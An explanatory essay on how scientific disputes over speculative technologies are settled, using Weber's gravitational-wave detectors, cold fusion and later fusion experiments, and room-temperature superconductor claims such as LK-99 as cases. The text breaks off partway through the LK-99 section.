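# How scientific disputes over the feasibility of speculative technologies get settled

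## What is a feasibility dispute, and what does it mean to settle one?

A feasibility dispute is a disagreement among informed people about whether a proposed technology can work, in principle or in practice. Some of these disputes begin with an effect claim, a claim that somebody has already observed a surprising phenomenon. In 1989, for example, two chemists in Utah announced that an electrolysis cell was giving off heat from nuclear fusion, an episode now known as cold fusion. Other disputes begin with a design claim, a claim based on theory and calculation that people could build something that does not yet exist. In the 1980s, the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that machines could one day build products molecule by molecule (molecular manufacturing), though he had no such machine.

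Anyone with the right equipment can try to repeat the experiment behind an effect claim. A design claim has no experiment to repeat, so sceptics can only look for a mistake in the calculation or wait for someone to build the technology.

### Four questions inside one word

"Is it feasible?" can mean at least four things:

1. Does physical law allow it?
2. Can anyone make it at all, even once?
3. Can anyone make it useful, which usually means cheap and reliable enough to be worth having?
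4. When?

One of these questions can be answered yes long before a later one is settled. Work by Satyendra Nath Bose and Albert Einstein in 1924 and 1925 implied that a sufficiently cold gas should enter a state in which a large share of its atoms occupy the same lowest energy level. Nobody produced this state in a gas until 1995. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian of experiment, and Slobodan Perovic explain one of the obstacles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*. The successful group, under Carl Wieman and Eric Cornell, used rubidium, which should be solid at those temperatures. They got round this by preparing a vapour that quickly settles into an ordinary thermal spread of energies but takes a very long time to freeze. A reader of Einstein's papers could not have learned from them whether this method would become available, or when.

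Making a thing can be much easier than making it useful. The first hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, showed that people could set off fusion on Earth, but it did not show whether fusion could ever run a power station.

An answer to one of these questions can settle others. If a device is useful, somebody has made it, and if somebody has made it, it breaks no physical law. Conversely, if physical law forbids the device, the remaining questions lapse. Critics are therefore drawn to impossibility arguments (arguments from physics, mathematics or experience that a technology cannot work), because they can dismiss the whole subject without looking at a prototype. For the same reason, critics tend to claim more than they have shown. Showing that a machine would be ruinously expensive answers the question about usefulness, but not whether the machine can be made or whether physical law allows it. Proponents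 make the opposite mistake when they go from "no law forbids it" to "we will have it in twenty years".

### One success against many failures

Calling something impossible means claiming that every possible attempt would fail, so a single success refutes the claim. Such a success is an existence demonstration, a working instance which shows that the disputed thing can be done at least once, under stated conditions. Those conditions determine which claims the demonstration refutes. A demonstration at a few billionths of a degree above absolute zero refutes the claim that the thing can never be done, but not the claim that it can never be done at room temperature.

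Failures are weaker evidence against the claim that a technology is possible. This is because, as the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine pointed out, a hypothesis *h* implies an observation *e* only when combined with background assumptions *b*, including the assumption that the apparatus works. If *e* fails to appear, *h* and *b* cannot both be true, but logic alone does not determine which to give up.

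Franklin (1998), in *Experiment in Physics*, retells a case from the historian Peter Galison in which physicists designed a detector that could not record what it was later used to look for. The experiment went on to search for weak neutral currents, a type of particle interaction, but its original trigger recorded an event only when a muon came out. Neutral-current events produce no such muon, so the detector could have run for a decade without recording one, and that result would not have been evidence about whether neutral currents exist. The experimenters changed the trigger only after others had impressed on them how much the search mattered to theory.

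Suppose that, if a technology is possible, each serious attempt to build it has a probability *p* of succeeding. After *n* independent failures, the odds that it is possible are multiplied by (1 − *p*)^*n*. Six failures therefore divide the odds by a million if *p* = 0.9, but only about halve them if *p* = 0.1. If all six groups share a flaw, as they would if they had all copied that muon trigger, their failures count for little more than one.

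Failed attempts refute a claim that something is possible only when there is a reason to think they would have succeeded if the claim were true. That reason has to come from outside the failures, perhaps from a calculation of how large the effect should be or a test showing that the apparatus would have detected it. Critics are in the best position when the claim has a diagnostic signature, a measurable consequence that must appear if the claim is true and that rival explanations do not produce. If competent people look for the signature with instruments that could detect it and don't find it, that is strong evidence against the claim, because *p*, the probability of finding the signature if the claim were true, was close to one.

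### How disputes end

Disputes also stop for reasons that have little to do with evidence. The standard terms for how disputes end come from *Scientific Controversies*, a collection of essays edited by Engelhardt and Caplan (1987), whose case studies include nuclear power and the supposed cancer drug Laetrile. In one essay, the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguished three endings. Resolution occurs when evidence and argument come to favour one side by the field's own standards. Closure occurs when authority, a funding decision or social pressure ends the dispute, whether or not the evidence was sufficient. Abandonment occurs when people stop working on the question. Vallverdú (2005) observes in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?* that the division depends on whether the factors that ended the dispute were epistemic, meaning that they bore on what is true.

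In the same volume, the ethicist Tom Beauchamp instead distinguished five senses of "closure": closure by sound argument, consensus, procedure, natural death and negotiation. In *Ethical Theory and the Problem of Closure* (1987), he complained that the word does not separate controversies that end in final resolution from those that end short of resolution or truth. In all five senses, closure is the end of a controversy, and the process that led to it is a separate matter.

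Most of Beauchamp's list maps onto McMullin's. Sound argument corresponds to resolution, natural death to abandonment, and both negotiation and procedure (a vote, a court ruling, an agency's decision) to closure. Consensus is harder to place, since a field may agree because the evidence persuaded it or because the doubters lost their grants, and the two can look identical from outside. McMullin's scheme is therefore better for feasibility disputes, because applying it requires asking why the agreement came about. From here on, "closure" has McMullin's narrow meaning, although Vallverdú notes that Engelhardt and many later writers use it for any ending.

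A dispute can close in this sense and still reach the correct conclusion. For example, a funding agency can end a line of research on thin evidence and turn out to have been right.

### Weber's bars and the experimenter's regress

All of this assumes that one can tell a resolution from a closure by looking at the evidence. The sociologist Harry Collins doubted that the evidence was enough, and his main example was the search for gravitational waves, ripples in space-time predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity.

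Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, built the first working gravitational-wave detectors. Each was an aluminium bar that a passing wave should set ringing faintly. Other disturbances also make a bar ring, so Weber ran two of them far apart and looked for moments when both responded together. From 1969 he reported detecting the waves. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, notes that Weber's rate of detection was about a thousand times what calculations from general relativity allowed. Physicists still took him seriously, partly because his events seemed to follow a 24-hour cycle, as though they came from the centre of the galaxy. The cycle later disappeared from the data, and it should have lasted 12 hours anyway, because the Earth does not block gravitational waves. Other groups built detectors, and six experiments found no waves.

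Collins, who interviewed scientists around North America in 1972 for his doctorate, did not think that six results against Weber's one were decisive. A good gravitational-wave detector is one that gives the correct result, but scientists disagreed about whether the correct result was "waves" or "no waves", and the only way to find out was to use a good detector. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. A believer in Weber could always reply that the other six had built poor detectors, and the reply was not absurd, since none of them was an exact copy of Weber's.

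According to Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, the critics' results were ambiguous in themselves, because an experimenter who saw nothing could conclude either that there were no waves or that he lacked the skill to find them. Then the physicist Richard Garwin stated in print, without hedging, that Weber was wrong, and this seemed to trigger similar statements from others. On this account, the dispute ended in good part through what McMullin calls closure.

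Franklin's reply starts from ordinary laboratory practice. A physicist with a new spectrometer first tests it on hydrogen, whose spectral lines are well known. If those lines appear, the physicist has reason to trust the instrument on an unknown sample. Scientists can also look at the same thing with different kinds of instruments. Biologists did this when electron microscopes and several kinds of optical microscope all showed the same pattern of dots in cells; it would be a preposterous coincidence if they all had the same defect. Franklin claims that such checks give good reasons for belief, though they don't guarantee a result, and that these reasons decided the Weber case.

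The details favour him. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them, but neither they nor Weber could detect such pulses with Weber's method of analysis. Weber replied that his method suited longer pulses than his critics expected, so they ran it on their own data and still found no sign of an effect. They also exchanged data and programs. Weber had admitted that a programming error had produced false coincidences, and he had reported coincidences between two detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. Critics also suspected him of adjusting his detection threshold until the signal looked best. He denied it, but Garwin and James Levine showed with a computer simulation that doing so could produce a signal where there was none.

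Collins did not change his position. The calibration pulse is a substitute for a gravitational wave, and Collins (1985) argued in *Changing Order* that one could dispute whether it mimics a real one. He thought Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the test. Collins also objected that he had never called the critics irrational or said that replication (the repetition of an experiment by an independent group) was impossible.

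Collins is right that, logically, no calibration can force a determined believer to concede, for the reason Duhem and Quine gave. But holding out meant making a new prediction that others could check. Weber did something of the sort in 1970, when he suggested that his bars might store energy which a passing wave released, making them far more sensitive than anyone supposed. Ronald Drever's group tested the idea by injecting pulses too weak to see and waiting for the bar to amplify them. Franklin reports that none became detectable in two months. A dispute that runs this way looks much more like a resolution than a closure, even if Garwin's bluntness ended it sooner.

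Franklin concedes in a note to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Collins's question about calibration deserves an answer, but he regards Weber's case as atypical, because in most experiments nobody doubts that the calibration signal is a fair substitute for the signal being sought. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's Regress Argument, Empiricism, and the Calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, found that calibration and measurement were thoroughly entangled in that far more complicated instrument, but argued that no experimenter's regress follows.

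Collins also provided the most useful contrast for technology when he followed a physicist who struggled to build a particular type of gas laser, despite having built such lasers before and knowing the experts. The difficulty never became a controversy because a working laser of this type could vaporise concrete, so everybody agreed about when one was working. Collins granted that here "the circle was readily broken". The regress arises when the effect is faint and people disagree about what success would look like. When a machine does something conspicuous, people can tell from the demonstration itself whether it works.

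### Dating a settlement

McMullin treated a controversy as a historical event with a place and a date. In the definition that Vallverdú quotes, a controversy exists only while substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on both sides. A workable way to date a settlement is therefore to record when the claim was first made, when most specialists came to agree, and when the dispute reopened, if it did. An effect claim dates from its first public report, and a design claim from the first published argument detailed enough to criticise. In some disputes, most specialists do not yet agree.

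A dispute has to count as settled when most experts agree, because requiring all of them to agree would give silly answers. Weber claimed in 1969 to have detected gravitational waves. Collins (2011) recalled that by about 1975, six years later, nobody believed Weber had seen them, and Franklin, who disagrees with Collins about why, puts the consensus in the same year. Weber never gave in, so a rule requiring unanimity would have counted the dispute as unsettled until his death in 2000.

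The date of agreement is the hardest of the three to determine, because discussion dies down both when researchers have reached agreement and when they have lost interest. In 1976 Weber published a long defence, with evidence that his results did not depend on the threshold. Franklin counted 14 citations of it, three of them by Weber's own side, against 149 for the 1970 paper, and found no attempt to answer it. That silence followed explicit published rejections, and researchers kept searching for the waves with better detectors, which suggests that they had reached agreement rather than lost interest.

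In September 2015 the two LIGO observatories, which use lasers instead of bars, recorded a gravitational wave. This settled whether people could detect the waves at all, but it did not reopen the dispute over what Weber had seen, because the wave was far too weak for his bars to register.

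## Why was cold fusion rejected so quickly, and why do some researchers still study it?

The cold fusion dispute began on 23 March 1989, when Stanley Pons, a chemist at the University of Utah, and his British collaborator Martin Fleischmann announced at a press conference there that they had achieved fusion in a glass cell at room temperature. Within six weeks most physicists had rejected the claim, and within eight months a US government panel had advised against any special funding for the subject. A small community of researchers kept studying it, and some of them now have government funding.

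### The cell and its heat

Deuterium is a form of hydrogen whose nucleus contains a neutron as well as a proton. Two deuterium nuclei release a great deal of energy if they fuse, but their positive charges repel each other, so fusion researchers normally heat them to temperatures like those inside stars. Pons and Fleischmann used electrolysis instead. *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail*, Barbara Levi's June 1989 article for the American Institute of Physics (AIP), describes their cell. A palladium rod 10 centimetres long and 1 to 4 millimetres thick stood inside a coil of platinum wire, in a bath of heavy water (water made with deuterium) and a dissolved lithium salt. A current split the heavy water, and deuterium entered the palladium, which can absorb almost one atom of hydrogen for every atom of metal.

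The main claim concerned heat. Michael Sailor, a chemist at Caltech, likened the measuring method to a leaky Thermos flask in Engineering & Science's *Quest for Fusion* (1989), an account of Caltech's own experiments. The flask leaks heat into a surrounding water bath at a known rate, so the temperature at which it settles tells the experimenter how much heat the cell is producing. The experimenter then subtracts the electrical power going in, apart from the share that leaves with the gas:

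excess power = *k* × Δ*T* − *I* × (*V* − 1.5 volts)

Here *k* is the leak rate in watts per degree, Δ*T* is how much hotter the cell is than the bath, *I* is the current, and *V* is the voltage. The 1.5 volts is roughly the voltage needed to split heavy water.

The excess is therefore a small difference between two larger numbers, and a modest error in either can create it. Suppose ten watts of heating keep the cell 40 degrees above the bath. A thermometer that reads two degrees too high then produces half a watt of "excess", or 5% of the input. A false excess can also appear if some of the deuterium and oxygen recombine inside the cell instead of bubbling away, because this releases heat that is treated as lost in the formula.

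Pons and Fleischmann thought their excess heat was much too large for such explanations. They reported more than 10 watts per cubic centimetre of palladium for over 120 hours, and said they had come in one morning to find a cathode (the palladium rod) melted and part of the apparatus destroyed. A Utah colleague, Cheves Walling, calculated that burning all the hydrogen a saturated cathode could hold would not release so much heat. They argued that the heat had to come from a nuclear process because chemistry could not explain it.

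### The missing neutrons

Fusion has a diagnostic signature, and anyone can work out how large it should be. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they nearly always do one of two things, with about equal probability. They form helium-3 and a neutron, releasing about 3.27 million electronvolts (MeV), or they form tritium and a proton, releasing about 4.03 MeV. The average is 3.65 MeV, which is 5.85 × 10⁻¹³ joules. A watt is one joule per second, so one watt of fusion heat requires

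1 ÷ (5.85 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² reactions per second.

Half of deuterium fusion reactions release a neutron, which makes about 850 billion neutrons per second for every watt. A cubic centimetre of palladium producing 10 watts should therefore have emitted nearly 10¹³ neutrons per second. Pons and Fleischmann reported about 10⁴, roughly a billionth of that.

In *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*, the Caltech physicist David Goodstein (1994) recalls asking a veteran nuclear experimenter, on the evening of the press conference, what he thought of Pons and Fleischmann's claim. "If it were true, they'd both be dead," the man replied. Known fusion reactions producing that much heat would also have released a lethal dose of radiation.

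The expected neutrons were missing from the same cells in which Pons and Fleischmann said they had seen heat, so this argument did not depend on anyone repeating the experiment. Believers could not answer it by blaming bad palladium, as they could when another laboratory found no heat.

Fleischmann and Pons attributed most of the heat to an unknown nuclear process. In ordinary fusion, two deuterium nuclei stay together as helium-4 and emit a powerful gamma ray only about once in a million times. Goodstein pointed out that inside palladium this rare outcome would have to become the normal one, and the metal would have to absorb the energy as heat, with no gamma ray. But the fastest response of a metal crystal is about a billion times slower than the nuclear event.

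The nuclei would also have to get close enough to fuse. At the distance that separates them in an ordinary deuterium molecule, Goodstein put the chance of fusion 40 or 50 powers of ten below what the claims required. The chance is extremely sensitive to distance, so bringing the nuclei ten times closer would close that gap. Replacing the electron in a deuterium molecular ion with a muon, a particle about 200 times heavier, draws the nuclei about 200 times closer and raises the fusion rate by some 80 powers of ten. Physical law therefore does allow fusion at low temperatures. Palladium, however, appears to move the nuclei further apart. Theorists at Brookhaven National Laboratory concluded in 1989 that the distance between hydrogen or deuterium atoms is always greater in a metal than in a free molecule.

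None of this rules out an unknown process. Many scientists thought at once of the Mössbauer effect, discovered in the 1950s, in which a whole crystal unexpectedly takes up the recoil of a nucleus emitting a gamma ray. As Goodstein points out, the effect occurs only in reactions much slower and less energetic than fusion, and it leaves the reaction unchanged. Still, the comparison gave people a reason to run the cold fusion experiment, and many did.

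### From the press conference to Baltimore

Caltech's attempt began the next morning, when two postdoctoral researchers, Sailor and Reginald Penner, took palladium wire from a laboratory. Working from little more than a newspaper story, they guessed the electrolyte wrong twice. A hopeful experimenter could also easily mistake stray radiation for a sign of fusion. In the first days, a Geiger counter near one cell picked up bursts that grew whenever Penner stepped closer, because it was detecting the luminous paint on his watch.

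By early April the group, under the chemist Nathan Lewis and the physicist Charles Barnes, had a faxed copy of the Utah paper and could use the right electrolyte. They soon found rods of the right thickness and pretreated them as Fleischmann's earlier papers described. They ran a cell built this way for more than 450 hours, moving it between a gamma-ray detector and a neutron detector, while identical cells ran in a calorimeter. The neutron detector was 100,000 times more sensitive than Utah's, according to Engineering & Science. They found neither heat nor radiation.

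They then looked for the mistake. Gordon Miskelly designed a copy of the Utah cell from newspaper photographs, using Pons's finger for scale, and put thermometers in several places. Pons and Fleischmann had relied on the bubbles to stir the liquid, but Miskelly found that some parts of it were hotter than others even while it bubbled furiously. This showed that the Utah design could give misleading temperature readings, but it didn't prove that the thermometer in Utah had been in a hot spot.

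Lewis's other criticism did more damage. Working backwards from the Utah paper, he and Miskelly found that the largest outputs, including the famous four watts for every watt supplied, were calculated rather than measured. Pons and Fleischmann compared output with input in three ways, and only one gave results well above break-even. That one assumed a cell voltage of 0.5 volts, which Lewis thought was about a sixth of the true value. At a current of one ampere, a cell draws half a watt at 0.5 volts and three watts at 3 volts, so two watts of heat would be four times the input in the first case but less than the input in the second.

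That refuted the headline figure but not the smaller excesses. A researcher named Nagy at Argonne National Laboratory checked the Utah calculations and, on reasonable assumptions about the electrolysis, found all but two of the excess-heat results correct. He suspected that an unknown chemical reaction produced the heat. New Energy Times has reproduced the papers that national laboratories sent to the government's panel in June 1989, including Nagy's check.

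A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found no excess heat and no radiation above background. More importantly, it challenged the gamma-ray evidence from Utah. When hydrogen in water captures a neutron, it emits a gamma ray of 2.22 MeV, and Pons and Fleischmann had published a peak at about that energy as evidence of neutrons. Richard Petrasso and his MIT colleagues recorded a real neutron-capture peak for comparison. They told the American Physical Society's spring meeting in Baltimore that the Utah peak was narrower than the detector could have produced. It also lacked the hump that scattered gamma rays leave at lower energies, and Pons and Fleischmann had overestimated the neutron rate from it by a factor of 40. The next week, in Los Angeles, Pons and Fleischmann said that they no longer had confidence in these measurements.

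Fleischmann was a consultant to Harwell, the British atomic energy laboratory, so its failure to reproduce his results is harder to blame on ignorance of his methods. In the spring, David Williams of Harwell described the laboratory's results so far as disappointingly negative.

The Baltimore meeting's sessions on cold fusion began on 1 May. Pons and Fleischmann had declined to attend. According to the American Physical Society's *Cold Fusion, Pulsars, and Z Particles at the APS Baltimore Meeting* (1989), nearly forty speakers offered very little support for the Utah experiment. Caltech's Steven Koonin had recalculated the natural fusion rate and found it some hundred million times higher than earlier estimates, but still extremely small. He attributed the Utah claim to "incompetence and perhaps delusion".

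Some groups did report positive results. Two at Texas A&M measured 10 to 25% more energy out than in, and one at Stanford saw heat with heavy water but not with ordinary water. Steven Jones of Brigham Young University, a rival of Pons and Fleischmann, claimed to detect a few neutrons but no heat. His fusion rate was 14 orders of magnitude lower than theirs, so confirming his result would not have supported their claim. A Yale and Brookhaven team copied his set-up closely, with better protection against cosmic rays, and found no neutrons down to a tenth of his rate.

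Several early confirmations failed when checked. Georgia Tech withdrew its claim to have detected neutrons after finding that its detector responded to temperature, and Brookhaven found that its counters responded to humidity. Such errors produce sporadic positive results around the world, as would a real but unreliable effect. Researchers could not distinguish the two by counting successes and failures, but they could by measuring the ratio of neutrons to heat.

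### The Energy Department's panel

The Secretary of Energy asked for a review of cold fusion on 24 April. Two days later, Pons and Fleischmann spoke to Congress, and the president of the University of Utah suggested that Congress contribute at least $25 million towards a cold fusion institute. The 20-member review panel, led by the chemist John Huizenga and the physicist Norman Ramsey, visited six laboratories and held public meetings. It issued an interim report in July and a final one in early November, as Irwin Goodwin recounts in AIP's *Fusion in a Flask*.

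The panel found that experimenters who reported excess heat had not detected enough fusion products to explain it. Some experimenters reported neutrons, but at levels about 10¹² times too low to account for the heat. The panel concluded that the evidence for a new nuclear process was "not persuasive" and recommended against special programmes or research centres, but it was sympathetic to modest support for "carefully focused and cooperative experiments" through existing channels.

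Ramsey wanted a softer document. He offered his resignation on the last day and withdrew it when the panel accepted a preamble he had drafted. In it he observed that even the strongest proponents could not produce the effect reliably, so a good experiment that found nothing could always be "discounted as merely not working for unknown reasons". He was describing the experimenter's regress, though he did not use the term. He concluded that nobody could yet say categorically that all the claims had been proved or disproved.

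When the dispute was settled depends on which specialists one counts. Goodstein puts it at 1 May, five weeks after the announcement. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026), a history written partly by people who work in the field, calls this date "a little Caltech-centric". It points out that in October 1989 the National Science Foundation and the electricity industry's research institute held a workshop for advocates and sceptics, where the physicist Edward Teller argued for continuing the work as pure science. The dispute can fairly be said to have been settled sometime between May and November, which is very fast in either case.

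### The defenders' case

Messinger and colleagues argue that cold fusion was rejected too quickly. In their view, most of the experiments called failed replications between March and October 1989 were not replications, because the experimenters had no proper description of what to copy. The first Utah paper omitted or was vague about how to prepare the palladium, load it and calibrate the cell. Messinger and colleagues also cite Peter Hagelstein of MIT, who reports that MIT had tested one cathode, while Fleischmann and Pons said in 1989 that only 10 to 20% of theirs gave heat.

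The arithmetic supports cold fusion's defenders on this point. If 15% of cathodes work, a single cathode will show nothing 85% of the time even if the effect is real. An experimenter would have to test 19 to have a 95% chance of at least one success. MIT's failure to detect excess heat was therefore weak evidence on its own. Its analysis of the gamma spectrum, which did not depend on having a working cell, was much stronger.

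The defenders' best physical argument concerns loading, the number of deuterium atoms in the metal per atom of palladium. At a conference in Maui in December 1993, American and Japanese groups reported that they never saw excess heat at loadings below 0.85 and nearly always saw it above that threshold. Loadings of 0.6 or 0.7 are easy to reach, but getting past 0.85 is hard. This threshold makes several null results from 1989 look less convincing, because their electrodes were loaded below it. Ames Laboratory measured 0.7 to 0.8 in its electrodes, and two experiments at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory reached about 0.7 and 0.82.

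But Sandia National Laboratories had loaded palladium to 0.9 by another method and detected no neutrons or charged particles. Anyone who thinks the process makes heat without radiation can dismiss this result, but only by giving up the usual evidence that the process is nuclear. The threshold was also proposed only after the failures. It would carry little weight until hostile laboratories loaded their palladium past 0.85 and saw the heat themselves. Goodstein, who found the Japanese data impressive, thought the field lacked such examination by rivals. At Maui, some groups also reported excess heat from ordinary water, which contains almost no deuterium. If those readings were wrong, similar calorimetry could be wrong with heavy water.

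Helium looks like a better signature for a process that makes no neutrons. Fusion to helium-4 releases 23.8 MeV, so one watt should produce about 2.6 × 10¹¹ helium atoms per second, or some 2 × 10¹⁶ in a day. That is measurable, but about 170 cubic centimetres of room air, roughly a teacupful, contains as much, so a leak can produce the same signal. Lewis thought that the helium Utah reported had probably come from the air. Sandia and the company Rockwell tested samples, including some from Texas A&M, where researchers had reported heat, and found no helium. To be persuasive, an experiment would have to show helium rising in step with the heat, in a cell shown not to leak.

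Michael McKubre, a leading figure in the field, wrote in 2008 that he knew of only one attempt to copy the original experiment exactly, by a French team under Lonchampt in 1996. The team reported excess heat of up to 5% below 70°C, about 10% between 70 and 99°C, and up to 150% at boiling, and put its maximum error at 1% of the input power. But the largest excess appeared at boiling, when heat is hardest to measure. A boiling cell loses most of its heat as vapour, so experimenters have to infer the heat from how much liquid is missing. If some of that liquid left as droplets instead of vapour, they count heat that the cell never produced.

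Messinger and colleagues also argue that the field deserved a low bar for further study, because wrongly dismissing a source of clean, cheap energy would be an enormous loss. This argument would hold even if cold fusion were unlikely. The panel asked whether there was convincing evidence for the effect, but they say it should have asked whether there was convincing evidence against it. This is a reasonable argument about how to spend research money, since a small programme of careful tests would have been cheap compared with the roughly $30 million that the panel thought Americans had already spent. However, it gives no reason to believe the reported heat was real. The panel's call for modest support was also close to what Messinger and colleagues wanted, although applicants found the money hard to get.

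### What was resolved, and what merely closed

In 1989, scientists rejected the claim that ordinary deuterium fusion heated the Utah cells, and that conclusion has held. The cells produced at least a billion times too few fusion products to explain the reported heat, and Pons and Fleischmann withdrew the measurements they had offered as evidence of those products.

Whether some palladium cells give off unexplained heat is a separate question. Oak Ridge National Laboratory told the panel about one cell with an energy imbalance of around 10% that lasted several hundred hours, and two others that produced somewhat under 20% excess energy for a few hours and did not do so again. Drifting instruments are the most likely cause, but finding the cause takes time and money, and by 1990 few respectable laboratories would spend either, so this part of the dispute ended mostly by closure. On the first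 anniversary of the press conference, David Lindley, an editor at the journal *Nature*, wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner.

Cold fusion's reputation then did much to keep the question closed. Goodstein called it "a pariah field". By his account, its papers almost never appeared in refereed journals, so outsiders did not criticise them, and its members felt besieged, so they did not criticise one another. His friend Francesco Scaramuzzi, an Italian physicist, answered Lewis's objections one by one in a seminar in Rome in 1993. He had a cell that averaged the temperature of the whole liquid, controls with ordinary water, and reports from others of bursts of heat far larger than the energy their cells could have stored. The senior professors listened politely, but Goodstein thought they took none of it in.

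The sociologist Bart Simon called this condition "undead science" in his 2002 book of that name. The field had conferences, careers and results, but no scientific standing. It survived because a few patrons had reasons to keep funding it. Toyota built Pons and Fleischmann a laboratory in Nice through a subsidiary, the Japanese trade ministry committed $30 million over four years to "new hydrogen energy", and the American electricity industry contributed some money in case the effect proved real. Scaramuzzi's agency could hardly refuse to support him, because his early announcement had rescued its budget. This support counts against the view that lack of money alone held cold fusion back. With that much funding, a real effect of the size claimed in 1989 should have led to a procedure that sceptics could follow to reproduce it.

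In 2004 the Energy Department reviewed cold fusion again, at the request of researchers in the field. Eighteen reviewers read a survey written by leading proponents, and nine of them also attended a one-day meeting. *Gatekeeping* reports that a third of the reviewers were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were occurring at low energies. The reviewers were nearly unanimous that agencies should consider individual, well-designed proposals. A third is far more than the field's reputation would suggest, but after fifteen years, most reviewers were still unconvinced by the best case its advocates could make.

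Cold fusion still carries a stigma. George Musser reports in Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) that a journal rejected a paper the philosopher Huw Price had co-written on attitudes to cold fusion in 2026. Price thinks scientists have dismissed cold fusion too readily, and have also been too quick to dismiss that criticism. Journals reject many papers, though, so one rejection is weak evidence of prejudice.

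### Later tests

In 2015 Google convened and funded a group from several institutions to re-examine cold fusion. The panel had recommended something similar in 1989, but this effort had money and avoided the frenzy of that year. The group published its conclusions in *Nature* in 2019. GPS Daily's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* reports that the group found no evidence to support the claims but identified several questions worth pursuing. Because its members had set out to give the idea a fair hearing, their failure to find evidence is harder to dismiss than the hurried failures of 1989, and it moves the question of unexplained heat some way from closure towards resolution.

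One member, the chemist Curtis Berlinguette of the University of British Columbia, later built a bench-top machine called the Thunderbird Reactor. A palladium foil forms one wall of an electrochemical cell. On the foil's other side, a plasma source fires deuterium ions into the metal, where some hit deuterium already lodged there and fuse. Berlinguette's team found that the neutron count rose as the beam filled the foil with deuterium, then levelled off. When they switched on the cell to drive in more deuterium from behind, the count rose by another 15%, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points in the preprint, *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium*. *Nature* published the result in August 2025.

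This result doesn't vindicate Pons and Fleischmann, although some readers thought it did. The science writer Philip Ball explained this at the time in *Has the case for fusion gone cold*, stressing how little the two experiments have in common. The beam causes the fusion, as beams have done since 1934, and the electrochemistry only supplies more targets for it to hit. The neutrons appear in the usual way, and nobody reported excess heat. Nature Asia gives the output as about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input. By the calculation above, that output corresponds to about 850 neutrons per second. Pons and Fleischmann had claimed watts of heat with no beam and almost no neutrons.

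The US government has also returned to the subject. In 2023, the Energy Department's agency for risky research, the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), funded eight projects. *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2025) describes an ARPA-E-funded experiment that combined a beam with electrochemical loading at much lower energies, from 6.5 down to 0.25 thousand electronvolts (keV). The researchers used palladium and titanium foils a quarter of a millimetre thick and counted both neutrons and protons.

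Electrons in a metal partly shield the charges of the nuclei, and physicists describe this by adding a "screening" energy to the collision energy. Reported values usually range from a few tens to several hundred electronvolts. Above 2.5 keV, Karahadian and colleagues could fit their palladium results with screening energies of 0.8 keV for the beam alone and 1.7 keV with electrochemical loading. Below 2.5 keV, the fusion yield stopped falling, which the screening model does not predict. At the lowest energy, the yield was about 10¹⁸ times the theoretical rate for bare nuclei.

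That factor is so large mainly because the bare rate at such energies is almost zero, and the fusion the team detected is still many orders of magnitude too weak to be a source of energy. The plateau may be new physics. It may also be an artifact, because a few stray ions with more than the nominal energy would produce most of the fusion at the bottom of the range. Repeating the measurement with a different ion source would help to tell which. Even 0.25 keV is about ten thousand times the energy of thermal motion at room temperature. When the team turned off the beam but left the electrochemical loading running, the closest their apparatus came to the 1989 cell, the proton signal fell to background.

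## Why was one superconductor claim settled in weeks while others took years?

Below a certain temperature, a superconductor carries electric current with no resistance and pushes magnetic fields out of its interior. Mercury, the first known superconductor, does this only below 4.2 kelvin (K), about −269°C. A material that did it at room temperature (about 295 K) and ordinary pressure could cut losses in power grids and rid hospital scanners of their bulky cooling systems. Several groups have announced such materials. These are effect claims, like cold fusion, but some were settled much faster than others. A Korean claim of July 2023 lost nearly all its support in 24 days, whereas the journal *Nature* took almost two years to retract an American one from 2020.

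### Two signatures and their imitations

Experimenters usually measure small resistances with four contacts. Two drive a current *I* through the sample and the other two measure the voltage *V* along it, so the resistance is *V* ÷ *I*. Almost no current flows through the voltage contacts, so the resistance of the wires doesn't affect the result. A voltmeter reads about zero across a superconductor, but it also reads about zero when a voltage contact is cut off from the current. This can happen in a sample that mixes metal and insulator, because the insulating grains around a contact can isolate it as they cool while current still flows through metal elsewhere.

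Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Review on zero-resistance phenomena in mixed phases*, describe running into this with a mixture of two niobium compounds. One sample's resistance dropped sharply at 72 K, and below 20 K it was about 10⁻⁵ ohms, close to the smallest value their instrument could detect. The curve was almost indistinguishable from a superconductor's. They then measured each stretch between neighbouring contacts separately and found that one had become so resistive it isolated a voltage contact. About 3% of their samples gave such a false zero, and none of those showed any magnetic sign of superconductivity.

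The magnetic signature has its own imitations. The field inside a material is

*B* = μ₀(1 + χ)*H*

where *H* is the applied field, μ₀ is a constant and χ is the material's susceptibility. In an ideal superconductor χ is −1, so the field inside is zero. Physicists call this expulsion the Meissner effect. Many ordinary materials are diamagnetic, meaning that they oppose a magnetic field slightly, with a χ just below zero. Even frogs and strawberries will float in a strong enough field, as Harris (2023), in *'Room-temperature superconductor' LK-99 fails replication tests*, points out. A weakly ferromagnetic flake can also tip up on a magnet with one edge resting on it. Showing that something floats is therefore not enough. The two signatures are much more convincing together, because a disconnected voltmeter cannot expel a magnetic field and a strawberry has plenty of resistance.

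### LK-99

On 22 July 2023 Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues in South Korea and the United States posted two preprints about a material they called LK-99. It was lead apatite, a lead phosphate mineral, with copper in place of some of the lead. They said it superconducted at ordinary pressure up to about 400 K, hotter than boiling water. They cited a sharp drop in resistance, sudden jumps in voltage as they raised the current, strong diamagnetism, and a video of a fragment half floating above a magnet.

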